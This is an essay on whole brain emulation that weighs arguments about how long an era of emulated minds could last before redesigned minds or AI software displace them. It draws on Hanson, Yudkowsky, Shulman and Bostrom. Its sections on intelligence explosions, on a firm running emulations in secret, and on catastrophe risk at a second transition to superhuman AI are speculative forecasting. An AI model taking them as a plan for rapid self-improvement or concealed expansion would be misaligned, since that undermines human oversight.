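# From brain emulations to redesigned minds: how an emulation era could end and how long it could last

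## Emulated minds, redesigned minds and the length of an era

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of copying a human mind into a computer. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes the basic procedure, which is to scan the structure of a particular brain in detail and build from the scan a software model that behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Nobody has yet done this for a human brain. Because software costs so little to copy, a firm that had emulated one good contract lawyer could run a million copies of her, which is why the idea has attracted economists as well as neuroscientists.

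Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, uses "em" for an emulated human mind that its owner can copy and run at different speeds. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) works out what would follow if ems became cheap. They would displace humans in most jobs, and the world economy might double every few weeks. Ems would still be organised like human minds, because engineers would have copied them rather than designed them. People or ems might later learn to redesign minds deliberately, and the redesigned minds might then displace the plain copies.

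Hanson expects the period between the first emulations and redesigned minds to span many doublings of the economy. Others expect redesign to follow the first emulations so quickly that there would hardly be an emulation era. Still others expect artificial intelligence, or a working theory of the brain, to arrive before anyone can emulate a person, in which case there would be no emulation era.

### Copying without understanding

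In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, the science writer Horgan asked Hanson to summarise the idea, and Hanson answered with an analogy from computing. Suppose a useful program runs only on an old machine. A programmer could watch it, guess how it works, and write a new program that does the same thing. Or she could write an emulator, which makes the new machine behave like the old one, so that the old program runs as before and she never has to learn how it works. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, had earlier compared the procedure to "porting" software, which a programmer can do without understanding the program if she understands the language it was written in, which for a brain is the behaviour of its cells.

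An emulation needs a brain scan, models of the cells and enough computing power. The scan has to capture the connectome, which is the map of neurons and the synapses that join them, and enough chemistry to distinguish types of cells and synapses. Most participants in the 2007 workshop behind the Sandberg and Bostrom report thought this would take a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Such a scan would probably destroy the brain. Magnetic resonance imaging is the best candidate for a harmless method, but the drift of water molecules during the measurement limits its resolution in living tissue to about 7.7 micrometres. That is about 150 times the width of the thinnest nerve fibres.

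A cell model is a mathematical description of how one type of brain cell turns inputs into outputs. The models must also include update rules, which describe how neurons and synapses change with experience, or the emulation won't be able to learn. Early estimates of the computing power needed varied widely. In *After Life*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1989) took the number of instructions per second a computer needs to do the work of a retina, multiplied it by 10,000 for the whole brain, and got 10 trillion. Hanson's 1994 essay assumed a hundred times as many. The figure depends on how much detail the models need, which nobody knows.

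Sandberg and Bostrom also give a formal definition that separates emulation from mere imitation. Let x(t) be the state of a system at time t, I its inputs and O its outputs. The state changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and the outputs depend on the state by a rule g, so that O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with state X(t) and its own rules F and G, simulates the original if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, for the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the original only if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of states. A program written to mimic someone's conversation could therefore at best simulate that person, because an emulation has to reach the same outputs by the same internal steps.

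No brain would pass a strict version of this test. Even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny initial differences grow until the copy behaves differently from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the emulation does something the original might equally well have done.

Brain emulation depends on an assumption called scale separation. In a computer, currents and logic operations exist on such different scales that an emulator can copy the logic and ignore the electrons. A turbulent fluid has no such gap, so nobody can predict the large swirls without modelling the small ones. If the brain is like the fluid, emulating it at the level of cells is infeasible. Most of the workshop's participants guessed that the gap lies somewhere between networks of firing neurons and models that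 also track the chemistry inside cells. No existing model, even of a small animal, combines all the components listed in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*: wiring, some non-neuronal cells and hormones, neural activity, and the changes that activity makes in the wiring.

Philosophers have also questioned whether anyone could copy a brain's parts without understanding the whole. Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, compares the assumption that this is possible to modelling a swarm of gnats. If modellers know how one gnat reacts to its neighbours and simulate thousands of them together, the motion of the swarm should appear by itself. But Todd Feinberg holds that all the layers of the brain's organisation work together and that none emerges above the others. Shores argues that if Feinberg is right, modellers would have to understand the higher layers beforehand. This inference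 seems weak as it stands, because a model that contains every cell and connection also contains the links between layers. The objection therefore requires some further influence on the cells that the cell models leave out.

Sandberg and Bostrom concede that nobody could build an emulation without some functional understanding of the brain, since researchers need theories to decide which data matter and to check whether the finished model works. The people who built the first em would therefore know a great deal about brain cells and something about larger structures. Much of the dispute is about whether they would know enough about those structures to start redesigning minds.

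### Origins of the idea

Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea to a 1929 book by the scientist J. D. Bernal, who imagined synthetic parts gradually replacing living brain cells. Most later writers know the idea through Moravec's scenario. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978) describes a robot surgeon who models a clump of about 100 neurons in a conscious patient, lets the patient switch the model in and out with a button, and removes the clump once the patient notices no difference. The surgeon repeats this until the skull is empty. Moravec (1988) brought a version of the story to a wide public in *Mind Children*.

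Sandberg and Bostrom describe Hanson's 1994 essay as the first look at the economics of copyable minds. Their own 2008 report covers the engineering and leaves out the social consequences. Hanson returned to those consequences in his 2016 book, *The Age of Em*. A revised edition with 18% more text followed in 2018.

Moravec and Hanson disagreed about what happens after a mind is copied. In Moravec's 1989 article, adapted from *Mind Children*, the patient's copied mind runs a thousand times faster than before and starts to alter its program almost at once. It first slows the onset of boredom, then enlarges its short-term memory and then its long-term memory, and these are "but the first of many changes". Hanson's uploads (his word in 1994) stay much the same for a long time. The two writers assumed different levels of knowledge about the brain. Moravec's surgeon has "a comprehensive understanding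 of human neural architecture", which makes quick self-modification unsurprising, whereas Hanson imagined researchers who had good models of small brain units but did not yet understand the larger organisation.

### From a copy to a new design

The changes that someone could make to a population of emulations run from very mild to very deep:

- choosing whom to copy, which alters no individual mind
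- tweaks, such as shifting one parameter in all cells of a given type
- resized brain regions, with more or fewer cells of the kinds already there
- replaced parts, where a cheaper program does the job of a piece of emulated tissue
- a new design, on a plan that no brain has ever had

Even the mildest of these, which leaves the minds themselves unaltered, could produce a world very unlike ours. Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of the 1,000 most productive people, who would be about as exceptional as today's heads of state and Olympic gold medallists.

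A tweak is a small change that leaves an emulation's organisation as it was, while a redesign deliberately changes that organisation, giving the mind abilities or costs that copying and tweaking could not. Hanson assumes in *The Age of Em* that ems "cannot be usefully reorganized, beyond a limited set of tweaks", and he allows for about a thousand useful tweaks by the time competition has pushed wages down close to the cost of hardware.

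The changes in the middle of the list are harder to classify. A slightly larger memory region, wired like the old one, is close to a tweak. A region that can hold more than any human could, with new connections to use the extra capacity, is a redesign, but no obvious size separates the two. Replacing parts raises the same difficulty. In Moravec's 1978 story, the surgeon sometimes merges the models of several clumps into one equivalent program that runs more efficiently. One such merger changes almost nothing, but if most of the tissue were replaced this way, the mind would have a new internal organisation and might cost much less to run.

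Hanson has drawn the boundary between emulated and redesigned minds in different places. In 1994 he listed merging distinct copies and splitting off "partials" of minds as examples of the substantial modification that would end the period. *The Age of Em* includes a section on partial minds in its description of em society and treats mind merging as a variation on the main scenario. Any estimate of when redesign begins therefore depends somewhat on what its author counts as redesign.

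### The beginning and the two ends of the era

The emulation era is the period in which emulations do most of the world's work. It does not start with the first successful emulation, which might be slow and very expensive. In his interview with Horgan, Hanson said the "age of em" starts when ems are cheap enough to displace humans on almost all jobs, and ends when the economy changes again into something new.

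Two developments could bring that second transition about, and Hanson named both in 1994. Redesigned descendants of emulations might take over the work. Or AI software might do so, meaning artificial intelligence that people have written or trained from scratch and not copied from a brain. The earlier of the two ends the era. If S is the date at which emulations come to do most of the work, R the date at which redesigned minds would displace them, and A the date at which AI software would, then the length of the era is

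L = min(R, A) − S

and if A comes before S, there is no era. The formula puts unequal burdens on the two sides. Anyone who argues for a long era has to show that both R and A come late, while a single early date is enough for a short one.

In each case, the date that counts is when ems are displaced, not when their replacement is invented. Hanson wrote in 1994 that AI would have to reach human level "at competitive hardware costs". A program as capable as a person but a hundred times more expensive to run than an em would take few jobs from ems. Software that beat ems only at particular tasks would not end the era either, just as calculators did not end the employment of accountants. Likewise, one brilliant redesigned mind in a laboratory would not end the era unless its work made R or A come earlier.

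### Three measures of length

Writers on this subject measure the length of an emulation era in three ways, which can give very different results. The simplest is calendar time. The second is economic doublings, the number of times the world economy doubles in size before the era ends. Ten doublings multiply output by about a thousand. The third is subjective time, the time an emulation experiences, which equals calendar time multiplied by the emulation's speed relative to a human.

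An em that runs at 1,000 times human speed, which Hanson considers typical, experiences 1,000 months, or about 83 years, in one calendar month. (Moravec, assuming the same speed-up, rounded this to a century.) If the economy also doubles once a month, each doubling lasts about a human lifetime for the em, but only a month for someone with an ordinary brain.

The measures suit different purposes. Calendar time matters most to biological humans, who would have to adapt, save or legislate as it passed. Doublings track economic growth but only roughly track technical progress, because Hanson expects an em economy to grow more by adding hardware and workers, and less by innovation, than ours does. Subjective time shows how much room there is for careers, customs and institutions to change, but it depends on how fast a given mind runs. When Hanson claimed in 1994 that the era might last a long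 time, he added the qualification "at least subjectively to uploads running at the dominant upload speed".

Hanson estimates that an em's hardware cost is roughly proportional to its speed, so one em at 1,000 times human speed costs about as much to run as 1,000 ems at human speed. The fast em finishes a long chain of thought sooner, which helps most when each step of a task has to wait for the one before. On tasks that divide easily among many workers, the 1,000 slower ems would do about as much in the same calendar month.

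So two people can agree on every date and still disagree about whether the era is long. Hanson roughly estimates that the whole era would last a year or two by the calendar, which an em running at the typical speed would experience as between one and two thousand years.

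## The case for a long emulation era

Hanson bases his figure of a year or two on the history of economic growth. He has two further arguments for expecting many doublings. The first, about the slow progress of AI software, bears on A, the date when such software would displace ems. The second, about the structure of brains, bears mainly on R, the date when redesigned minds would displace ems.

### Past eras of growth

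Hanson counts three human eras so far: foraging, farming and industry. Each had larger social groups and faster growth than the one before it, yet roughly the same number of people lived in each. If the next era continues the pattern, its economy will double in less than a month. The em population would grow very quickly too, so the era would reach the usual number of people after a year or two.

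*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) quantifies the pattern by fitting a sequence of growth modes, each with its own fixed doubling time, to 54 estimates of world output, the oldest for about 2 million BC. Nobody measured output for most of that time, so the economic historian Brad De Long had inferred it from population estimates, and Hanson replaced the oldest of those estimates with newer ones. His preferred version has three modes.

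| Growth mode | Doubling time | Date it became the larger part of the economy | Doublings of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | more than 9.2 so far |

The modes overlap. If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one, total output in this version is

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

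where the number a sets how sharply the new mode replaces the old. When a is 1, the two simply add up, and a larger a means a more sudden switch. The best fit gave 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour. It gave 0.094 for industry, which helped farming as much as it displaced it, so that the change has been very gradual. This is why industry overtakes the older economy only around 2020 in the fit, and why the actual world economy doubles about every 15 years and not every 6.3.

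In the fitted history, farming doubled output about 250 times as fast as hunting had, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. Another 250-fold speedup would cut the doubling time from 6.3 years to 1.3 weeks, and a 140-fold speedup would cut it to 2.3 weeks. Hanson also uses a third comparison, with the growth of the largest animal brains before humans existed, and gets 2.1 weeks.

These three numbers agree closely but depend on the choice of formula. A plain sum of four modes matches the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% rather than 1.7%. Its most recent modes have doubling times of 58 and 15 years, and when Hanson applies its past jumps to the next mode, he gets a doubling time of about 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. Ten doublings would take anywhere from six months to forty years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), his first announcement of the work, accordingly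 gave a wider range for the next doubling time, from one month to four years.

Hanson also refitted both versions to data ending in 1900 to test how well they would have predicted twentieth-century growth. Output grew 37-fold. The sum of four modes predicted 35-fold growth, but his preferred version predicted only 22-fold because it put the full arrival of industry too late. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time barely changed, however, so he trusted the growth rates more than the dates.

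Hanson has a separate reason to expect fast growth from ems. He notes that today's factories could duplicate their own mass in a matter of weeks, and that an em economy could manufacture workers as quickly as machines, so a shortage of labour would no longer hold growth back. The doubling time of about a month therefore has some support from engineering as well as from history.

The estimate of the era's length has much less support. In the fitted history, hunting and farming each lasted about eight or nine doublings of world output. If industry had lasted as many, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Hanson gets 2067 or 2075 by counting only the doublings after industry becomes the larger part of the economy. The rule is a poor guide to when an era will end, because the date can shift by most of a century depending on how one counts. It also disagrees with the estimate that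 the emulation era would last a year or two, since eight or nine doublings at one a month would take less than nine months.

The longer estimate comes from counting people, which is awkward to do with ems. Hanson expects most ems to be temporary copies that finish a short task and then end. If each of these copies counted as a person, the era would reach the usual total much sooner.

All these calculations rest on only three human eras and the two transitions between them. The blog post *A note on historical economic growth* finds no very strong reason for growth modes to follow any particular pattern, although it accepts Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess. In a later version of his paper, Hanson (2000) wrote that the record only "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

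The record also doesn't show who would do the work in the next era. AI software that made the economy double every two weeks would continue the pattern as well as ems would. The record doesn't show what would come after that era either. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview about the book, Hanson said that something else might follow after a year or two, "I know not what".

Other researchers doubt that history divides into modes at all. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted world output since 10,000 BC with a single accelerating curve. In simplified form, and leaving out the random shocks that his full model includes, the curve is

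g = s × y^B

where y is output, g is its growth rate and s is a constant. If B is zero, the doubling time never changes. If B is above zero, each doubling takes less time than the last, and output becomes infinite at a finite date. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, an essay by Ben Garfinkel, Roodman put B at about 0.55. His model's median date for infinite output is 2047. He takes this as a sign that the model must stop applying at some point, since output cannot really become infinite.

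On such a curve, farming and industry are small variations in a long rise. We would have no reason to expect the next era to contain a set number of people, or the economy to settle at one doubling a month while em society took shape. The economy could still grow explosively, but Hanson would have no basis for estimating the next era's length from the lengths of earlier ones.

Roodman's own tests partly support Hanson. When he fitted the curve to data up to 1700 and simulated many possible futures, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of them. The curve was also too low for 1870 and 1913, even when Roodman included the data up to each date, and it has been too high since 1990. A single curve therefore misses something about the industrial revolution, and Roodman accepts that growth may accelerate in episodes. Garfinkel ran a similar regression on population before 1700 and estimated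 B at between roughly −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes steady exponential growth. He gave the result little weight because the population data are so bad. He recalled that even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at that time differed by up to 15%.

Hanson has looked for independent evidence in archaeology. *Testing My Growth Model* argues that his model implies a smooth acceleration from about 100,000 years ago until farming reached nearly full speed about 5,000 years ago, with no separate revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. He cites stone-tipped spears that were 200,000 years older than archaeologists had expected, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with artefacts typical of much later villages. But a single accelerating curve also implies a gradual start to farming, so these finds don't favour either account.

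### The innovation ladder

Hanson published his second argument in 2016, in reply to people who thought AI software would arrive within hours of the first ems. He measures progress in doublings of the economy rather than years. Economies now grow mainly through innovation, he reasons, so the economy doubles when abilities have doubled on average across all sectors. If AI research keeps its usual pace relative to other fields, a faster economy brings human-level AI in fewer years but after the same number of doublings.

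The calculation has four steps:

1. At past rates of progress, AI software would need two to four centuries to reach human level in a typical subfield.
2. The world economy doubles about every 15 years, so three centuries contain twenty doublings.
3. Suppose ems arrive when AI is halfway there. Ten doublings are left.
4. If the em economy doubles once a month, those ten doublings take ten months.

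Hanson estimates that typical ems would experience at least ten centuries in those ten months, enough time for a great deal of cultural change before AI software catches up.

His estimate of ten doublings would become twenty if half of an em economy's growth came from making more ems, which needs no new ideas, because each step of innovation would then take two doublings. The estimate could also change because progress in AI depends partly on better computer chips, which he expected to improve more slowly, relative to other technologies, than in the past.

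However, researchers could inspect and experiment on emulated brains, which might help them write AI software. If that doubled the pace of AI research relative to other fields, only five doublings would be left. Hanson doubts the effect would be that large, because programmers find it hard to learn much from other people's tangled code. A million very fast ems could also work on AI, but he replies that extra researchers bring diminishing returns.

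These adjustments fit into one formula:

doublings left = steps left ÷ (relative pace of AI research × share of growth due to innovation)

If ten steps remain, the relative pace is 1 and all growth comes from innovation, the answer is ten. Halving innovation's share raises it to twenty, and doubling the pace of AI research lowers it to five. Both changes together leave it at ten.

The calculation concerns only AI software. It estimates A but not R, because no step in it covers research into changing ems. The era therefore lasts ten or twenty doublings only if redesigned minds take at least that long to displace plain copies.

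The first premise has held up worst. Hanson extrapolated from AI progress up to 2016, whereas current forecasts mostly put human-level AI years or decades away. His conclusion is very sensitive to this difference. If human-level AI software took thirty years to develop at the economy's present growth rate, the economy would double only twice before it arrived, and ems that arrived halfway through would have just one doubling before it.

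The third step is also weaker than it looks. Hanson argues in *The Age of Em* that AI will be less than halfway to human level when ems arrive, but he infers this from the same slow rate of past progress. If AI progresses faster, ems must also arrive sooner for this to hold. The estimate of ten to twenty months agrees well with the year or two that he drew from history, but both assume that the economy doubles about once a month, so their agreement doesn't support that assumption.

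### Brains as old, tangled code

Hanson compares brains to old software to argue that redesign would also take a long time. His fullest account is *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, an essay he wrote after *The Age of Em*. He uses "code" for both brain structures and computer programs, and attributes their differences to how each came about.

Programmers keep complicated code manageable through abstraction, which replaces several similar pieces of code with one more general piece, and modularity, which limits the connections between parts so that a change to one forces few changes elsewhere. When they need a new program, they usually start with an empty file and write something modular, because memory is cheap enough that they can add as much code as they like. They put limited effort into finding the best overall organisation.

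Brains take up space and use a lot of energy, and evolution never separated their software from their hardware, so new code required more tissue. The only alternatives were to delete old code or represent it more compactly. Hanson infers that evolution spent eons searching for better abstractions and ways to combine functions. He thinks the resulting brain is well integrated and very general, but hard to divide into parts that work on their own.

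Hanson points to several features of brains that fit this account. Brains are densely connected throughout, tolerate local damage, and seem to use all their parts for each step of an unfamiliar task. They also seem to resist software rot, the tendency of a program to become fragile and harder to change as people keep adapting it. Programmers deal with rot by periodically rewriting the program from scratch. People become less mentally flexible with age, so what a brain has learned seems to rot slowly, but he sees little sign of rot in the older evolved systems that do the learning.

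If he is right, an engineer who changed one part of an em would disturb many others. Tweaks could still work, but reorganising the mind would require either understanding those connections or running an enormous number of trials. Hanson therefore expects ems to keep all the major human capacities, though some might have less interest in art, sex or parenting.

Hanson uses the same account to argue that AI software would be slow to take over from ems. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he claims that matching brain software at what brains do best would, for a long time, require unrealistically large investments in artificial software. He also compares ems to older technologies that survived newer ones. People still walk despite cars and trains, and builders still use wood despite steel, because no single technology suits every purpose. Mental work is at least as varied, so he expects ems to keep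 many jobs while artificial software gradually takes others.

These considerations led him to raise his estimate of the chance that the book would be a useful guide to the future from 5% or more to 80%. But the estimate covers much more than a long era as defined here. He thinks the book would still be relevant even if ems earned only 10% of world income, in which case they wouldn't be doing most of the work.

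Hanson's theory of code predicts that programs written by other programs will be even more modular than those people write, less well organised, and quicker to rot. He proposed this as a test but had not found data on it. A reader of the essay replied that programmers already regenerate automatically generated code whenever its specification changes, and almost never edit it by hand. That fits the prediction, but regenerating such code takes one command, so programmers would do it whether or not the code rotted. Even clear confirmation of the prediction would support the theory only for computer programs, leaving open whether brains are as hard to alter as Hanson thinks.

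### The argument on the Extropy list

Hanson had defended an earlier version of the comparison in 2016 on the Extropy list, a mailing list about future technology. His main opponent was Rafal Smigrodzki, who had spent several years in a failed search for genes involved in wiring part of the brain. Their disagreement was about the difference between source code and object code. Programmers write source code with meaningful names and comments, and a computer translates it into object code, a list of machine instructions that people find very hard to read. Hanson maintained that a brain scan would yield something like tangled object code, and that even 100 megabytes could take a very long time to figure out.

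Smigrodzki (2016), in *sciam blog article*, agreed about part of the brain. He wrote that the midbrain and the structures below it are tangled with wiring that genes specify in detail. But he thought the cortex was highly modular and probably ran one fairly uniform learning procedure throughout, so most of the complexity in an adult's cortex would come from experience. He compared the cortex to AlphaGo, the program that had just beaten a champion at the board game Go. AlphaGo's learning procedure was far simpler than the network it produced over millions of games. Someone who wanted to improve such a mind could work on the procedure and let the learned details form again.

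Hanson answered that a small but complicated part of the brain could delay everything if engineers took a long time to find a working substitute for it. Smigrodzki replied that the complicated parts mostly deal with the body, for instance by integrating signals from the gut, and matter little for intelligence. He added that research would become much easier once brain circuits were in a computer. An experiment that alters a mouse's brain takes six months to a couple of years, whereas a programmer can change code and see the first results in five minutes.

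In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) asked his opponent to imagine having only the object code for dozens of old financial programs that did similar work. He argued that it would be very hard to extract a general design for a financial system from them, and that designing a generic brain from scans of particular people would pose the same problem.

Smigrodzki thought brains would be easier in several respects. Financial programs differ in language and structure, but human brains share one basic design. Whole sciences describe how brains work, which partly makes up for the missing source code. Brains also organise themselves from simple beginnings, so a designer might need to know only a few principles. As evidence that brains are modular, he cited devices that read signals from a few hundred electrodes and move a limb, bypassing the cerebellum and the spinal cord.

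Hanson disagreed. Programs for statistical analysis also learn from data, he wrote, and old ones would be just as hard to decipher. He argued that nobody knew whether the brain worked on a few principles without "masses of other implementation details", or whether its parts shared one "language". He also thought one successful device was too little evidence that brains were more modular than ordinary software. Smigrodzki had suggested that engineers could clear out an em's clutter and keep its important memories. Hanson compared this to making an old program young again, which programmers try to do by reorganising its code, with limited success.

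Hanson was right that the electrodes prove little, because a device can work around a damaged pathway without anyone knowing how the rest of the brain would respond to a new design. But his own argument is an analogy, and the facts he said nobody knew could turn out to support it or undermine it. The outcome may also differ between brain regions, and a redesign that improved only the cortex and left the brainstem alone could still produce a much more capable worker.

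His two descriptions of the brain are also hard to reconcile. In 2016 he called it spaghetti code, meaning code so tangled that nobody can follow one part by itself. In the later essay he credited it with unusually good organisation and abstraction. A system can be both dense and well organised, but good abstractions usually make code shorter and easier to explain once someone has found them. If brain code is as good as he claimed in the later essay, researchers might struggle for a long time and then make rapid progress after a few discoveries.

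The evolution of the brain is another reason for doubt. Smigrodzki agreed with another list member that the genetic difference between chimpanzee and human intelligence takes up much less than 9 megabytes, and guessed that the essential part might be as little as 9 kilobytes. Even if his guess is far too low, evolution greatly increased what a brain could do without starting from a new design. But evolution had millions of years and an enormous number of animals to work with, so this history doesn't show that engineers could find such improvements quickly.

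Programming has changed since Hanson made the comparison. In a case reported in July 2026, AI systems ported Bun, a 535,496-line program that runs JavaScript, in 11 days. Size and complexity alone may therefore protect old code much less than Hanson assumed.

But a port keeps the original's design, and the AI systems started from readable source code. The Bun project is therefore more like making an em, which Hanson had likened to porting, than like redesigning one. A closer test of redesign would give an AI system only Bun's object code and ask it for a reorganised version with new abilities.

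## The case for rapid redesign after the first emulations

People who expect a short emulation era mostly point out that ems would include scientists, whom firms could copy as freely as other workers. Carl Shulman made this argument to Hanson in late 2008, during a long blog debate about whether a machine intelligence could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". Hanson's main opponent, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, was less sure that ems would be easy to improve but thought Hanson's own assumptions implied they would be. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and many of the comments.

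### Hanson's 2008 scenario

In his post *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson imagined that brain emulation arrives without any other form of machine intelligence. Once a project with a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups try. Most fail within a decade, but eventually one produces an emulation that is clearly sane and cooperative, though very expensive to run. Its engineers then try to simplify the model, checking after each change that the emulation is still sane. Hanson expected them to cut the cost by several orders of magnitude fairly easily, after which further savings would be hard to find. They would start selling emulations once one cost much less than the skilled person it replaced. Their closest rivals would be about a year behind.

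Hanson expected some groups to try larger reorganisations of their minds only after ems had spread through the economy. The range of possible improvements would be vast, but these groups would find the easy ones first, and his years in AI research led him to expect that the rest would be very hard. Meanwhile, the economy would settle at a new, faster rate of growth. He thought a still faster kind of growth might begin within a few years, so even in 2008 he did not expect the emulation era to last long in calendar years.

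### Cheaper ems and better ems

Yudkowsky objected to the easy savings. His argument has three premises:

1. Engineers could make ems perhaps a thousand times cheaper to run without driving them insane.
2. They could not do this without understanding how the emulated mind works.
3. People who understood it that well could also improve it.

It follows that by the time ems were cheap enough to sell, their makers would be able to redesign them.

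Hanson rejected the second premise. He replied that the first emulation would probably include far more detail than it needed, and that he had estimated the savings relative to that wasteful starting point. If the first model tracked the chemistry of every synapse, for example, engineers might discover by trial that a simple equation works just as well. They would have learned what a synapse has to do, but very little about how billions of them produce a thought.

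This answer works well for the early savings but less well once engineers have removed the waste and have to replace working tissue with something simpler. In the discussion under *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online guide to a book by Nick Bostrom, one reader described a continuum from copying a brain in detail to inferring its principles, with better understanding reducing the computing an emulation needs. If that is right, engineers would gradually learn some of what they need for redesign by cutting costs.

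Yudkowsky argued that Hanson could not assume both large savings and minds that nobody knew how to upgrade. He was not predicting that ems would be easy to improve. In the same comment, he listed the difficulty of modifying their "brainware" among their ordinary disadvantages and described them as people in silicon instead of carbon.

### A workforce that can copy itself

Shulman (2008) replied to Hanson's scenario in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*. His argument concerns the moment when an em engineer first costs less than a human one:

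1. At that moment, a few thousand human engineers are still making substantial progress on emulation software.
2. The project can now turn computing hardware directly into engineers. With a large share of a country's server farms it could run many millions of them, all copied from very able people.
3. Each improvement in the software lets the same hardware run more engineers, who then make further improvements.

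Shulman concluded that a project with enough hardware would set off an intelligence explosion, in which each gain speeds up the next. He expected a government to take over any successful project it knew about and supply the hardware. A firm that stayed hidden could raise money by having its ems create music, games and books, which it would sell online without revealing who made them.

If 5,000 people had spent ten years developing the first cheap em, ten million ems running at human speed would do the same amount of work in about two days. They might not make the same progress in that time, though, because some steps have to wait for the results of others.

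Shulman also sketched a model. Let s be the number of researcher-years already spent on improving emulations, h the amount of hardware, and e the number of em researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

ds/dt = h × e(s)

so research accumulates at a rate that depends on the hardware and on how good the software has already become. Shulman wrote that ten times the hardware needed for steady doubling would cause an immediate explosion. His equation implies something milder. With h fixed, a project with ten times the hardware follows the same path ten times as fast, and a process that was going to fade still fades. Whether it accelerates depends on how strongly e rises with s, which Shulman did not estimate.

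Hanson called the argument "a basic economic confusion". He wrote that selling ems at a profit makes a firm rich, but wealth doesn't make it better at finding improvements, and anyone else with money can pay for research too. Yudkowsky answered that the leading firm would get its researchers "wholesale instead of retail". Hanson replied that an em's real cost to its owner is the rent the owner could have earned by hiring it out, so there is no wholesale discount. The economist James Miller added that a firm with inferior ems but good prospects could borrow whatever it needed. Shulman maintained that as long as only one project knew how to make cost-effective ems, it would get far more from each dollar spent on research than anyone else would. He also doubted that lenders could rely on a court to make such a project repay them.

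Most of this exchange is about whether one project could leave the others behind, which matters a great deal for who would hold power but much less for how long the era would last. If Hanson is right that rivals can soon rent equally good em researchers, work on redesign speeds up across the whole industry. Hanson also expects the easy improvements to run out, and this does bear on the era's length. Shulman accepted that returns would diminish but thought the size of the new workforce would outweigh this.

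Shulman had also asked Hanson whether emulations could write a superhuman AI within a month, especially with working brains to experiment on. In his scenario, an emulation studies the relevant research for a hundred years in eight hours, which requires running at about 110,000 times human speed, and then splits into a million copies running at 1,000 times human speed. In a month, the copies would do about 83 million years of work. Hanson replied to his critics that the post had assumed no other machine intelligence and that other scenarios would need other posts.

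### Inside the black box

Near the end of the debate, Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's models contained only "black boxes" that behaved like humans and were cheaper to make. Nobody in the models ever opened a box to enlarge the brain or rewrite its software. He added that the boxes weren't even faster than humans. One reader disputed this at the time, and it is untrue of Hanson's later work.

Yudkowsky used chimpanzees to argue that adding more minds of the same kind is no substitute for a better kind. A chimpanzee's brain has about a quarter of the volume of a human's, but four chimpanzees cannot do the work of one person. A fairly small change to an ape's brain produced a species that transformed the planet, and designers could eventually make much larger changes. Neurons also work at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors, and Yudkowsky saw no reason to think that the brain's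 software was any nearer to its limits than its hardware. He therefore expected the first greatly improved minds to break with the past at least as sharply as the first humans did.

Hanson answered that he trusted models of growth that thousands of specialists had tested over decades, and that Yudkowsky's concepts had no such record. Yudkowsky thought those tests were of little use here because all the data came from human economies. He was right about that limit, but the chimpanzee comparison is evidence only of how much a better brain might achieve, not of how soon engineers could build one.

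Hanson also offered a different explanation of why humans left chimpanzees so far behind. Genes cannot cross between the species, so chimpanzees could not acquire the improvements in human brains. Among humans, useful inventions spread by imitation, and he asked why a discovery by one AI would not spread to others in the same way. Yudkowsky replied that a person can't simply install a better cortex.

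An em could perhaps install a new cortex, because its brain is already software. That makes Hanson's picture of shared improvements more plausible for ems than for biological humans, but it doesn't lengthen the em era. If every em installed the new cortex, plain copies would still disappear, because they had upgraded rather than lost their jobs, and they might even want to. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, a forum post, hypothesizes that minds close to being emulations would quickly choose to become something else, much as Moravec's patient did.

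The mathematician I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't apply directly to ems. In his argument, people design a machine more intelligent than themselves. The machine is better at design than they are, so it can design one more intelligent still, and so on. But a copy of a brilliant physicist is no more intelligent than the physicist, so someone still has to design the first more intelligent mind. Running many ems at high speed may help a great deal with that research, but it doesn't guarantee success.

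### Bostrom's second transition

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2008 report on brain emulation, considers whether people worried about AI should promote emulation as a safer route. One difficulty is that AI far more capable than any em would still be possible, and a world full of fast em researchers would be well placed to build it. Anyone who came safely through the arrival of ems would then face a second transition, to such AI.

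The two risks combine. Let r₁ be the chance of catastrophe when ems arrive, and r₂ the chance of catastrophe at the second transition if the first goes well. The total is

r₁ + (1 − r₁) × r₂

Suppose, for illustration, that going straight to AI carries a 20% risk and that the arrival of ems carries a 10% risk. The emulation route is then safer only if r₂, the risk from AI once ems exist, is below about 11%, so having ems first would have to nearly halve the danger of AI. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but its effect on the total risk is unclear.

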